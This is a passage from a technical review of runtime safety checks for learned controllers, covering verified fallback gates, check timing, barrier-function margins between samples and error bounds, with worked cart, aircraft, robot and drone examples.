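Engineers also set a time limit for the controllers and for the check. If a controller enters an infinite loop or the check takes too long, the gate keeps the stored sequence, as it does after a rejection. The plant loses time by beginning an emergency manoeuvre that may have been unnecessary. When a later sequence passes, the main controller takes over again. The stored sequence never runs out, because its last command can repeat forever, so the cart would stay safely at a standstill even if no check ever finished again. But the timer and the code that sends the next stored command have to work every time. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that they cannot crash the operating system the gate depends on.

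### When does the main controller stay in charge?

A gate that rejects everything also satisfies the safety theorem. The cart would brake once and never move again. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, on transparency, which states when the gate never interferes. It has three conditions:

- Every command from the main controller is recoverable, meaning that a permanently safe sequence exists from the next state, whatever the disturbance.
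- Whenever a permanently safe sequence starting with the proposed command exists, the fallback controller finds one.
- The gate accepts every permanently safe sequence.

If all three conditions hold, the plant always executes the main controller's command. The proof goes through the control step in order. A suitable command sequence exists, the fallback controller finds one, the gate accepts it, and its first command is the one the main controller proposed.

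Real loops meet these conditions only approximately. An optimiser may stop before it finds a good escape route, and a gate that uses reachable sets rejects some harmless plans. If a gate interferes too often, engineers can still use the theorem to find out which condition fails and improve that part. None of these changes can endanger the plant as long as the gate accepts only permanently safe sequences.

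### Tests with aircraft and robots

Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards the opposite side, so they would all meet in the middle. The main controller simply directs each aircraft to its destination. The fallback controller uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks are a lossy compression of lookup tables that take up hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu was meant mainly for encounters between two aircraft.

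The gate required a sequence to keep the aircraft 1,500 ft apart and to end with every aircraft nearly level and the distance between every pair growing for several seconds. The aircraft can then fly straight on without getting closer. At constant velocities, the squared distance between two aircraft is an upward-curving quadratic function of time, so once it starts growing, it keeps growing. The first stored plan was for all aircraft to circle clockwise forever.

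With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 ft of each other. With the gate, the closest distance was 1,602 ft. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but took large detours, keeping the aircraft at least 5,342 ft apart. With the gate, the aircraft came within 1,600 ft of each other and stayed much closer to the direct routes. Fifteen aircraft collided without the gate. With it, they stayed at least 1,500.5 ft apart, forming a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. In a seven-aircraft case, changing the required separation to 1,000 or 500 ft took one new number in the gate, whereas the networks would have needed new tables and training.

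These results do not show that the check is fast enough for real aircraft. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, so one processor simulating 15 aircraft in turn would take about 16 s to simulate one minute of flight, but the loop chooses a new action every two seconds. A real group with the same computer would often have to fall back on its stored plans, and might circle safely without making progress.

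The robot tests used optimisation-based controllers, which the experimenters made unreliable by limiting their iterations. Twelve robots had to cross a circle while staying at least 1.7 length units apart. The gate rejected ten proposals, and all the robots reached their targets without coming closer than 1.724 units to each other. In a run with seven robots, the fallback controller produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The gate rejected it, and the previously stored sequence brought the robots to safety. A verified fallback would not have needed this protection, but verifying such an optimiser in advance is difficult.

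For the seven robots, the gate can also allow for uncertainty by computing reachable sets. On a laptop, this took about 1.5 ms of each 300 ms control step with inexact measurements of position and velocity, and about 2 ms with small disturbances at every step. The computation was fast because the robots' equations are linear. The aircraft's equations are nonlinear, and Mehmood and colleagues simulated each of its plans only once, without disturbances.

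Even when a reachable set can be computed quickly, it grows with the length of the plan, because a fixed list of commands does not respond to measurements. If a robot's speed is uncertain by 0.1 units per second, a plan of 12 steps, or 3.6 s, adds 0.36 units to the uncertainty about its position. That is about a fifth of the required separation, and the other robot in a pair can add the same amount.

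### A network in place of a slow optimisation

A predictive controller computes a plan at every step, so its plans can also serve as stored plans, but the optimisation is slow. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, train a network to produce the whole sequence of commands the optimiser would choose. The gate can then check the sequence with a single simulation of the plant, whereas an optimiser has to simulate and improve plans repeatedly.

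To pass, a plan must satisfy all constraints and end in a terminal set, a region around the target where a simple terminal controller can keep the plant forever without violating a constraint. After each step, the gate prepares the next stored plan by deleting the command it just executed and appending one from the terminal controller. This shifted plan goes through the remaining states of the old plan and then one more state in the terminal set, so it is still safe. The induction proof then works as in Black-Box Simplex.

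But a safe plant may never reach its target. For example, if the network proposes at every step to wait one step and then move, every plan may be safe, but the plant never moves. Hose and colleagues prevent this by letting the network's plan replace the stored one only if it is safe and its total penalty is no higher. The total is the sum of a penalty for each step, which is positive away from the target, and a final penalty for the last state.

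Let V(t) be the cost of the plan selected at step t, and ℓ(t) the penalty for that step. The shifted plan no longer includes ℓ(t). It includes one extra step in the terminal set, but engineers design the terminal controller so that the final penalty drops by at least as much as the extra step costs. The shifted plan therefore costs at most V(t) − ℓ(t). Since the selected plan costs no more than the shifted one,

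V(t + 1) ≤ V(t) − ℓ(t).

Adding this up over all steps shows that the penalties ℓ(0) + ℓ(1) + … total at most V(0). Because the penalties are positive and their sum is bounded, they must approach zero, so the plant converges to the target. In the example, the wait in the stored plan is over and its next step is to move. A plan to wait again has a higher total penalty, so the gate rejects it.

Hose and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a chemical reactor with two state variables and a quadcopter with ten. The quadcopter had to avoid a wall. They compared the method with applying the network's first command without checking it.

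| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs with the gate | 100% | 100% |
| Stored plan used | 48.8% | 8.16% |
| Time for network and check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
| Time for full optimisation | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |

The reactor's gate rejected the network's plan and used the stored one almost half the time, although the network alone was nearly always safe. Of the rejected plans, 99.9% failed the cost test and only 0.2% violated a state constraint. For the quadcopter, 72.5% of the rejected plans violated a state constraint. Engineers therefore need to record why a gate rejects plans, because the rejection rate alone does not show how dangerous the network is.

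The quadcopter's optimisation took about 16 control steps, so it could not have run inside the loop. The network with its check was about 7,500 times faster, but this figure depends heavily on the solver. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the quadcopter benchmark with different solver settings and on another computer. There, the optimisation took 21.6 ms on average, and the network with its check took 0.36 ms, which is 60 times faster. The network's time also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.014 ms, compared with 34.8 ms for the optimisation.

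### A looser cost test

Close to the target, the stored plan and the network's plan both cost almost nothing, and the strict test rejects plans over tiny differences. Clement, Farsang and colleagues allow the new plan to cost slightly more than the stored one. The allowance at each step is at most a fraction η of the penalty paid in the previous step, with η below 1, so

V(t + 1) ≤ V(t) − (1 − η)ℓ(t).

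The cost still falls at every step until the plant reaches the target, and the convergence proof still holds. But the bound on the total penalty rises from V(0) to V(0)/(1 − η), a tenfold increase at the experiments' setting of η = 0.9. The gate applied 98.3% of the network's plans for a simulated vehicle, up from 35.7%, and 97.1% for a robot arm, up from 4.4%. A constant allowance could produce similar rates but would not guarantee convergence.

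The networks mattered less than these rates suggest. When Clement, Farsang and colleagues started each run with an optimised plan and then only shifted it, never using the network, the total cost was at most 1.59% higher than with repeated optimisation. For the robot arm, using the network made the result slightly worse. A good first plan stays good in a simulation without disturbances. The network helped much more when the first plan was safe but poor. The total cost of following that plan was 11% to 71% higher than with repeated optimisation, and the network reduced this gap to between 0.1% and 5.3%.

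In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen remove the need for a check during operation. Like Hertneck and colleagues, they start from a predictive controller that tolerates a bounded error, but they build the network so that its error provably stays within the bound. A network that misses the bound has no guarantee, whereas the gate of Hose and colleagues protects the plant whatever the quality of the network. A bad network only makes the gate use the stored plan more often.

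### How far ahead can one check reach?

A stored plan can contain more than one step of the learned controller's behaviour. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) develops gatekeeper, in which the plant follows the untrusted planner up to a switching time and a backup manoeuvre after that. The manoeuvre must bring the plant into a backup set, where a known controller can keep it safe forever. The gate simulates the plan only until the plant enters this set, so a finite simulation proves safety for all time. The gate tries different switching times, and if none gives a safe plan, it continues with the plan it committed to earlier. *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025) uses the same construction to plan flights in urban air traffic.

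With this design, one check can cover many control steps. If the cart is moving at full speed 2.3 m from the wall, it can follow its learned controller for 0.9 s and still stop in time. That covers 45 control steps and gives the next check three times as long as it needs.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare gatekeeper with two related methods in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. One of them, model predictive shielding, tests only a switch to the backup after a single control step. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the learned controller alone wherever model predictive shielding does, and possibly in other states. For example, if a car at a level crossing would stop on the tracks by driving forward for one step and then braking, model predictive shielding keeps it from crossing. Gatekeeper can choose a later switching time, so it may find that the car can cross first and brake on the other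 side. But both methods judge the learned controller by whether a backup manoeuvre can follow, so Miller and colleagues' objection that such rules can be needlessly strict still applies.

The switching time also bounds the lost performance. Agrawal and Panagou measure performance by how far the plant deviates from the untrusted planner's path. This deviation is zero until the switch and can't be negative, so a full optimisation can reduce it by at most the amount that the chosen plan incurs after the switch. In a simulated formation flight around obstacles and restricted zones, gatekeeper found nearly optimal plans in about 1% of the time that a general-purpose solver needed.

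If no good backup manoeuvre is available, the gate can search for one at random. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a gate that predicts the state after the learned controller's command and randomly draws hundreds of command sequences starting from that state. If at least one sequence is safe and ends in a state where the plant can remain, such as standstill, the gate executes the learned controller's command and stores the best sequence. Otherwise it uses the sequence stored earlier. The sequences must last longer than the plant's stopping time, so the cart needs sequences of more than 25 control steps.

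Drawing more samples makes the gate less likely to intervene unnecessarily. If more than 10% of the sequences the gate could draw were safe, the chance that all 757 samples would miss them is less than 0.9⁷⁵⁷, which is far below 10⁻¹⁶. The gate can still reject when a safe route exists, if it almost never samples that route. In simulated road intersections with three, four and five vehicles, a learned controller caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 of 100 cases. The gate prevented all of them, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases, so at least 4, 9 and 23 interventions were unnecessary.

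### Keeping recovery plans open for a slow reasoner

Sometimes the slow check has to choose among several fallbacks. A delivery drone may find its landing pad occupied, and the best alternative depends on what is happening on the ground. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) leaves this choice to a large language model, which is too slow for the control loop. The paper assumes that the model will answer within K control steps.

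A fast anomaly detector determines when to query the language model. It turns a description of each camera image into a list of numbers, compares the list with those from earlier, uneventful flights, and raises an alarm if even the closest matches differ too much. In normal operation, the planner computes the path to the landing pad and a recovery plan for each available alternative, such as another landing site or a holding zone. All recovery plans share their first K steps. After an alarm, the drone follows these shared steps while it waits for the language model's answer, then either continues with the corresponding recovery plan or returns to its task.

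The shared steps make the drone slow down, because at high speed it would soon be unable to reach some of the alternatives. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone satisfies its constraints throughout, always has at least one recovery plan, and takes at most one step more than the planning horizon to reach the region the language model selects. In 500 simulated scenarios with a delay of up to 1.5 s, it reached that region every time. An earlier planner that kept a fallback available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that started planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15%.

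The guarantee covers the flight to the selected region but not the choice of region. In a text-based test with unusual air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms for 10% of the harmless ones. Newer models may well do better. The detector can also miss an anomaly, in which case the system never queries the language model.

Delay is a more basic problem. In measurements for the real drone, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 s on average and GPT-4 almost 19 s, so a limit of 1.5 s would have been too short for either. Sinha and colleagues don't specify what the drone should do if no answer arrives within the limit. It could default to any recovery plan that is still available, since each would satisfy the planner's constraints. However, it might then land on a roof that the language model would have ruled out because of a fire.

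In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) have a drone do its slow reasoning before an alarm. During normal flight, one model looks for possible landing sites, which takes about 6 s, and another lists dangers to expect, which takes 4 to 16 s. The drone stores the results. After an alarm, it needs only 0.011 s to judge whether a place resembles one of these dangers and 1.28 s on average to plan a path. It no longer needs the language model at that point, but the stored information can become outdated, and the drone still needs something safe to do for more than a second while it plans. The danger test is also imperfect. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version recognised 82% of the unsafe scenes and passed 98% of the safe ones.

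### What a stored plan depends on

The safety guarantee is proved by induction, so the loop needs a safe plan to start from. The cart can start at a standstill, and the F-16s started with a plan to fly in circles. If the starting state is known, Hose and colleagues also suggest running the full optimisation once beforehand. If neither option is possible, they propose applying the network without protection, and so without the guarantee, until it produces its first safe plan.

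The plan must also end in a safe state. Stopping is safe for a cart in front of a wall, but not for a car on a railway line or an aeroplane in flight. The final condition for the aircraft, that they fly straight and the distance between every pair grows, rules out collisions within the group but not with a mountain or other traffic. For predictive controllers, engineers have to prove that the terminal controller keeps the plant in the terminal set. Clement, Farsang and colleagues proved this for the vehicle and the robot arm. For the quadcopter and a chain of connected masses, they only tested the condition at many sampled states, so the guarantees for these two systems depend on the condition also holding between those states.

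Finally, the gate needs a correct model, as a proof done in advance does, and also an accurate measurement of the current state. In the tests of Hose and colleagues and of Clement, Farsang and colleagues, the simulated plant followed the same equations as the check. Under these conditions, the theorems already imply that every protected run is safe, so a 100% safety rate confirms that the software works but gives no evidence about a real quadcopter. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) adds that a widely used way of certifying gates does not make the safety argument independent of the learned component, although engineers usually assume it does.

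## How long may the loop run between checks?

A stored plan protects the cart only if the cart ends up roughly where the model predicted. The prediction gets worse the longer it runs without correction, so when checks are rare the cart has to keep a larger margin, or extra distance, from the constraints. Engineers can calculate the margin from the time between checks, or start from the largest acceptable margin and calculate how long the loop may run between checks.

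### How prediction errors grow

Suppose a check resets the prediction error to zero, because an exact result replaces the learned model's estimate of the state. Let E be the distance between the predicted and the true state from then on. The model misjudges how fast the state changes by at most d, which adds to E at every moment. Once the prediction is off, the model also calculates from the wrong state. If the rates of change at two states a distance E apart differ by at most LE, then

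dE/dt ≤ LE + d.

With E = 0 at the time of the check, the error after a time T is at most

E(T) ≤ (d/L)(e^(LT) − 1).

For d = 0.1 m/s and L = 1 per second, the bound is 0.08 m after 0.6 s and 1.9 m after 3 s, so waiting five times as long makes it 23 times as large.

Solving for T shows how long a loop with margin m may wait:

T ≤ (1/L) ln(1 + Lm/d).

With a margin of 0.5 m, the cart may run for 1.8 s between checks. Making the model ten times as accurate extends this only to 3.9 s, as does increasing the margin to 5 m. When errors grow exponentially, better models and larger margins therefore do little to reduce how often checks are needed.

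Many learned models predict in discrete steps, and *ATLAS* (2026) proves the corresponding bound for them. If each step adds an error of at most s and multiplies the existing error by at most G, the error after n steps is at most s(1 + G + G² + … + Gⁿ⁻¹). After 50 steps, the bound is about 10 times s for G = 0.9, 50 times s for G = 1 and 1,164 times s for G = 1.1. Engineers who measure a low one-step error on test data therefore learn little about a long prediction unless they also know G. The bound is guaranteed only if G holds at every state the prediction passes through. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) derives the same bound but treats its measured growth factor as a practical monitor, not as a certified constant.

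A real check also leaves some error, for instance from the sensors. *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability* (2021) accounts for this initial error by adding the term E(0)e^(LT) to its bound. With L = 1 per second, an initial error of 2 cm grows to nearly 4 cm after 0.6 s and to 40 cm after 3 s. The paper concludes that such a bound is not useful over long times and uses contraction theory instead.

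### When errors shrink by themselves

A controlled plant contracts if paths that start from different states move closer together. If they do so at rate λ, and the model adds error at a rate of at most d, the total error E satisfies dE/dt ≤ −λE + d. If E starts at zero, it never exceeds d/λ, because at that size the plant removes error as fast as the model adds it. With d = 0.1 m/s and λ = 1 per second, the error stays below 10 cm whether the next check comes after a second or a day. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), a tutorial, applies this argument to learned models by treating the model's error as a bounded disturbance, so the limit on E shrinks when more training data reduce the model's error.

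Contracting loops are the best suited to rare checks, but contraction often comes from feedback, so the loop may still need sensors that report the state at every step between checks. The value of d must also remain correct. If the brakes wear and d triples, the error can triple too, and the formula will not show it if engineers still use the old d. Engineers therefore need checks mainly to confirm d, and they need them more often when the plant or its surroundings change faster.

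### Adding the time the check takes

The result of a slow check is already old when it arrives. Suppose a check takes c seconds and the loop starts a new one every T seconds. The loop relies on each result until the next one arrives, by which time the state it was based on is T + c seconds old. If the cart starts a new 0.3 s check as soon as the last one ends, that age reaches 0.6 s, and the bound above gives an error of up to 0.08 m. With 1.5 s checks, the age reaches 3 s and the error can be up to 1.9 m.

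Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) prove a theorem about this timing in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. Their runtime monitor measures the state at intervals of ε. After each measurement, it computes a region containing every state the plant can reach within a certain period and checks whether a learned certificate satisfies its conditions there. If it finds a violation, the loop switches to the fallback, which needs a time h to bring the plant to safety. The theorem requires every check to finish within ε and to cover the next 2ε + h.

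The reason becomes clear from following one verification that starts at time 0:

1. Its verdict arrives by time ε. If it is positive, the plant carries on.
2. The next verification starts at ε, and its verdict may not arrive until 2ε. Until then, the loop has only the earlier verdict to rely on.
3. If the new verdict is negative, the fallback takes over at 2ε and needs until 2ε + h.

The first verification must therefore cover the period up to 2ε + h. The proof continues by induction, since each positive verdict covers the plant through the next verdict and any recovery that follows it. No verdict exists at the start, so engineers must verify the first ε + h before the loop runs.

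Henzinger and colleagues propose starting a new verification on another processor at every interval if a verification takes longer than ε. A verification that takes k intervals must then cover (k + 1)ε + h.

### How much clear track the cart needs

For the cart, ε = 0.3 s and braking from full speed takes 0.5 s. At 2 m/s, the cart covers 1.2 m in the two intervals and another 0.5 m while braking. Each check therefore has to verify 1.7 m of clear track, the same distance the cart needed earlier to postpone braking. If a faster computer reduced ε to 0.05 s, 0.7 m would be enough. With 15 processors that start a new 0.3 s check every 20 ms, the cart needs 0.64 m for the delay and 0.5 m for braking, or 1.14 m in total.

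Model error adds to the distance the cart needs. With d = 0.1 m/s and L = 1 per second, it adds 0.20 m over the 1.1 s that a slow check has to cover and 0.08 m over the 0.6 s of a fast one, for totals of 1.90 m and 0.78 m. Driving more slowly also reduces the distance. At 1 m/s with the slow check, the cart needs 0.725 m before model error, almost as little as at full speed with a check six times as fast.

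These figures also limit how far apart the checks can be. With 10 m of clear track, ε could be almost 2.4 s if the model were perfect, but only about 1.5 s once the model's error is included. Doubling the clear track to 20 m raises this limit to only 2.1 s, because by then most of the extra distance is needed to cover the model's error.

### Verifying only the region ahead

A monitor that has to verify a certificate within a fraction of a second has a much smaller task than advance verification, which can take hours. Henzinger and colleagues compare the two by counting grid points. With 100 points along each state variable, advance verification of a plant with six variables needs the 10¹² points calculated earlier, but a single path through the same space needs only about 100.

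This comparison somewhat overstates the monitor's advantage, because nobody knows the exact path in advance and the monitor has to cover a region around it. If that region spans 5% of each variable's range, it contains 5⁶, or about 16,000, points. That number still grows exponentially with the number of variables, but it is 64 million times smaller than the number of points in the full grid.

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated satellite that has to stay within another satellite's line of sight as it approaches. The plant has six state variables and a control step of 0.1 s. Four neural networks of different sizes served as certificates. A ReLU network divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each one, so the conditions on a piece become linear inequalities. The monitor requires only the limits on the controller's commands, not a model of the controller.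 It uses these limits to compute the reachable region step by step. If the region contains no unsafe state, there is nothing more to verify. Otherwise, the monitor finds and checks a piece on the edge of the certified set, then works outwards through the neighbouring pieces that the satellite could reach.

An existing tool for advance verification proved the two smallest certificates correct in 50 and 253 seconds. It refuted the largest, which had 16 layers of 16 units, in 6 seconds, but gave no answer within two hours for the one with 8 such layers. The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average, even when checking 200 steps (20 s) ahead. It raised no alarms for the two correct certificates and found violations in the other two, including the one the tool had left undecided.

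The monitor found more violations when it looked further ahead. In the runs that the paper examines individually, violations appeared only beyond about 70 steps. In 323 runs from random starting states, the monitor found a violation of the largest certificate in 5 runs when it looked 40 steps ahead and in 181 when it looked 200 steps ahead. Forty steps cover 4 s, which is enough for a fallback that needs up to 3.8 s, so with such a fallback the faulty certificate would have been good enough in the other 318 runs. Looking further ahead than 2ε + h mostly leads to interventions that the satellite does not yet need.

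The theorem requires every verification to finish in time, but the experiment reports average times. Henzinger and colleagues warn that a monitor may have to check many more pieces when the plant is near the edge of the certified set, where a late result is most dangerous. If the plant is already about to leave the set, the fallback may also come too late. The experiment used a linear model of the orbit, and a nonlinear plant needs other methods to compute the reachable region.

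### Barrier functions between samples

The control barrier functions described earlier, which require the rate of change of B to stay at or above −αB, raise the same timing problem on a smaller scale. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that a plant can stay forever in the set where B ≥ 0 if, at every point on the set's edge, some available command stops B from falling. This reasoning assumes the controller can react at every instant, but a digital controller holds each command until the next sample while the state keeps changing.

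Suppose the controller could set the cart's speed directly, and let B be the distance to the wall. With α = 5 per second, the condition allows the cart to approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 0.2 m away. A controller that reacts continuously would slow the cart as it got closer, and the cart would never touch the wall. But if the controller holds the 1 m/s command for 0.3 s, the cart hits the wall after 0.2 s, even though the command satisfied the condition when the controller chose it. If it holds the command for 20 ms, the cart moves 2 cm and then has to slow to 0.9 m/s.

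The remedy is to add a margin to the barrier condition at each sample. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) compares several ways to calculate this margin. An earlier method uses the same exponential formula as for prediction errors to bound how far the state can move during the interval T, then bounds how much the barrier condition can change over that distance. Replacing the exponential with the state's maximum speed times T gives a much smaller margin. Both versions keep B's rate of change above −αB throughout the interval, which is more than safety requires.

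The paper's best condition only makes sure that B itself stays at or above zero. Let B′ be the rate of change of B at the sample, and suppose that it can fall by at most M per second afterwards. After a time τ, B is then at least B + B′τ − ½Mτ². The controller has to choose a command that satisfies

B′ ≥ −(γ/T)B + ½MT,

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Inserting this into the lower bound gives

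(1 − γτ/T)B + ½Mτ(T − τ),

and neither term is negative at any time up to the next sample. The plant is therefore safe between samples as well as at them.

The condition forces B to rise once it falls below MT²/(2γ), so the plant may be unable to use a strip of that depth along the edge of the safe set. The strip grows with the square of the interval. For M = 4 m/s² and γ = 1, it is 0.8 mm deep at 20 ms but 18 cm deep at 0.3 s. Under the older approach, the depth is roughly proportional to T when intervals are short. Breeden and colleagues calculated the smallest possible depths for a simulated vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle with a radius of 10 units:

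| Interval | Earlier exponential condition | Maximum-speed condition | Quadratic condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 s | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 s | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

At 0.1 s, the exponential condition is mathematically correct but useless for this vehicle. In another simulation, the vehicle got through a corridor 0.3 units wide with the quadratic condition but stopped with the best of the other conditions. Because the strip's depth grows with the square of the interval, an interval ten times as long needs a strip 100 times as deep.

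In the real cart, braking changes the speed at once but the distance only with a delay, so the command does not appear directly in the rate of change of the distance. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) extends the second-order correction to such constraints. In its simulations, a robot had to go around an obstacle and reach a target region within 5 s, with a new command every 0.1 s. An ordinary barrier controller drove the robot across the obstacle's boundary when it started out facing the obstacle directly or 15° off. The corrected condition prevented this, but at every heading tested, the controller eventually had no command that met all the requirements.

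In these simulations, a relaxed version of the corrected condition let the robot reach the target safely from every heading. The corrected condition sets a minimum value for the barrier function at the next sample. When no command can meet that minimum, the relaxed version lowers it, but never below zero, so the safety proof still holds. The relaxation makes a suitable command more likely to exist but does not guarantee one, so a loop that uses it still needs a fallback.

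Some engineers accept small safety violations between samples. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues guarantee only that the state is in or very near the safe set at the sampling times, and that faster sampling brings it arbitrarily close (*Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, 2022). They argue that stricter conditions depend on constants that are hard to estimate and often require extremely high sampling rates, whereas violations between fast samples may be too small to detect. Accepting these violations is reasonable when the controller samples every millisecond, because the cart moves 2 mm between samples, but not when a check takes 0.3 s, because the cart can move 60 cm in that time.

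### Fixed intervals and triggers

A fixed interval between checks has to be short enough for the most dangerous state the plant can reach, so most checks come earlier than necessary. A trigger, a rule that decides when to run the next check, can adapt the timing to the current state. Most research on safe triggers treats computing a new command as the resource-intensive step, but the same timing argument applies to checks.

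An event trigger continuously monitors an easily measured quantity and starts a check when it reaches a threshold. A self-trigger calculates the time of the next check in advance from the current state, so the plant needs no monitoring in between. Suppose the cart is 5 m from the wall. A check must start while the cart is still at least 1.1 m away, which leaves 0.6 m for the check and 0.5 m for braking. A self-trigger must allow for full speed, so it schedules the check after 1.95 s. If the cart moves at only 1 m/s, an event trigger that measures the distance waits 3.9 s. The advantage of the self-trigger is that the loop can reserve a processor for the check ahead of time.

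In *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions*, Yang, Belta and Tron (2019) calculate a safe period at each update. They use the formula for prediction errors to bound how far the state can move, with the state's current speed of change in place of d. Then they insert the worst case into the barrier condition and find the earliest time the condition could fail. The controller updates at that time, or earlier if needed to keep approaching its target.

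Their test plant was a point moving along a line, which had to stay between −10 and 10 and settle at −7. The point crossed the limit at −10 with a fixed interval of 0.75 s but stayed inside with the self-trigger, which updated more often as the point approached the limit. Near the target, the self-trigger's interval settled at about 0.32 s, so it needed more updates there than the fixed interval did. Yang and colleagues note that their method relies on an accurate model. They do not consider outside disturbances, which would require an additional margin in a real loop.

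With a learned model, the safe period is uncertain. *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (2020) calculates how long the controller can wait before computing a new command while keeping the plant safe with a chosen probability. That probability applies to a single interval, so if it is 99.9%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe through 1,000 independent intervals is only about 37%. *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism* (2025) uses a self-trigger for a controller that learns while it runs.

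### When events come too fast

A less obvious weakness of event triggers is that the time between events can shrink towards zero. Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions*. A point circles the centre of a disc of radius 1 and must not leave the disc. The controller lets it drift outwards, but more slowly as it nears the edge. The quantity B = 1 − r², where r is the point's distance from the centre, approaches zero but never becomes negative.

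The trigger requests a new command when the point has moved too far from where the controller last measured it. The permitted distance is proportional to B because there is less room for error near the edge. The point keeps circling at nearly constant speed, so the time between events shrinks with B. If the permitted distance is a quarter of B and the point moves one unit per second, events are about 25 ms apart when B = 0.1 and 2.5 ms apart when B = 0.01. The proof shows that this time can become arbitrarily short. The mathematical loop remains safe, but events eventually come too quickly for any real computer to keep up, and they reach that point much sooner if each one requires an expensive check.

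Event triggers that only have to bring a plant to rest avoid this problem under standard conditions, because the plant slows down as it approaches its resting point and so moves away from the last measured state more and more slowly. At the edge of a safe set, however, the plant may still move along the edge at full speed, like a car driving beside a wall.

The repair is to make the controller push the plant away from the edge. Taylor, Ong and colleagues require that, when the measurement is current, B rises at the edge at a rate of at least s, a positive constant. The loop can then tolerate a certain distance from the last measured state even at the edge. Let F be the plant's maximum speed, K the most by which the rate of change of B can worsen per unit of that distance, and σ the share of s that the trigger may use up. The time between events is then at least

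σs/(KF).

With σ = 1, s = 0.1 per second, K = 2 per second and F = 1 unit per second, this is 0.05 seconds. To leave 0.3 seconds for a slow check, s would have to be six times as large.

If the controller does not push back this strongly, engineers can add a small constant to B, which slightly enlarges the safe set. The controller then meets the requirement on the enlarged set, and a larger constant gives a longer minimum time. The guarantee now covers only the enlarged set, so that set must still fit within the real constraints.

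In *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023) avoid the enlargement by changing the controller. They add to each command a term that pushes B upwards, which works if the command can influence B everywhere on the edge of the safe set. They prove that a sufficiently short fixed interval then keeps the plant in the original set. Their formula for this interval is very conservative because it assumes that the state moves away from the last sample as fast as possible, and several of its constants are hard to determine. They therefore use an event trigger, and they use the fixed-interval result to prove that there is a minimum time between its events. In a simulated cruise control, slow fixed sampling let the car get too close to the one in front, while the event trigger kept a safe distance with less frequent updates than the fixed-interval theory requires.

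For a fast computation, it may be enough to know that a minimum time between events exists. When the check is slow, engineers also need to know its value, because the minimum has to be longer than the check takes. If they cannot establish that, the loop needs a stored safe plan for events that come too early. All these triggers also assume one error bound for a whole region of states, but a learned component may be accurate in most of those states and poor in a few. Some loops therefore use an uncertainty score to trigger checks instead.

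## Which steps should get the expensive check?

A loop needs far fewer checks if a quick calculation at each step shows whether the learned component is accurate there. The best such calculation is an error bound, a number that the true error of that step's answer cannot exceed. A bound below the tolerance proves that the step needs no check. When engineers can't compute a bound, they use an uncertainty score, which they expect to be high where errors are large. A low score suggests that a check is unnecessary, but the answer may still be wrong.

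Most experiments use these methods to steer simulations in which a learned component replaces a slow calculation. A mistake there makes the results less accurate but doesn't endanger lives.

### Computing a bound from the equations

Suppose we guess that x = 2.4 solves 4x = 10. Then 4x is 9.6, which is 0.4 short of 10. This gap is called the residual. The equation multiplies any error in x by 4, so the guess must be off by 0.4/4 = 0.1.

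Many simulations solve equations of the same form, Ax = b, but with thousands or millions of unknowns. If x̃ is a proposed answer, its residual r = b − Ax̃ equals A(x − x̃). If A makes every vector at least γ times as long, then

‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ‖r‖/γ.

Inserting an answer into the equations takes much less work than solving them, and the bound holds for any answer, including one from a neural network. The bound can be much larger than the true error, because A may lengthen that error by a factor much larger than γ. A large bound therefore doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, and some of the checks it triggers will be unnecessary.

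For a very large simulation, even the residual takes a long time to compute. Engineers can reduce this time with a reduced-order model. They run the full simulation for a few settings and extract a set of basic shapes from the solutions. Other solutions are then approximately weighted sums of these shapes, so at each time step the computer finds perhaps a hundred weights instead of a million unknowns. For many equations, it can also compute the full simulation's residual directly from the weights.

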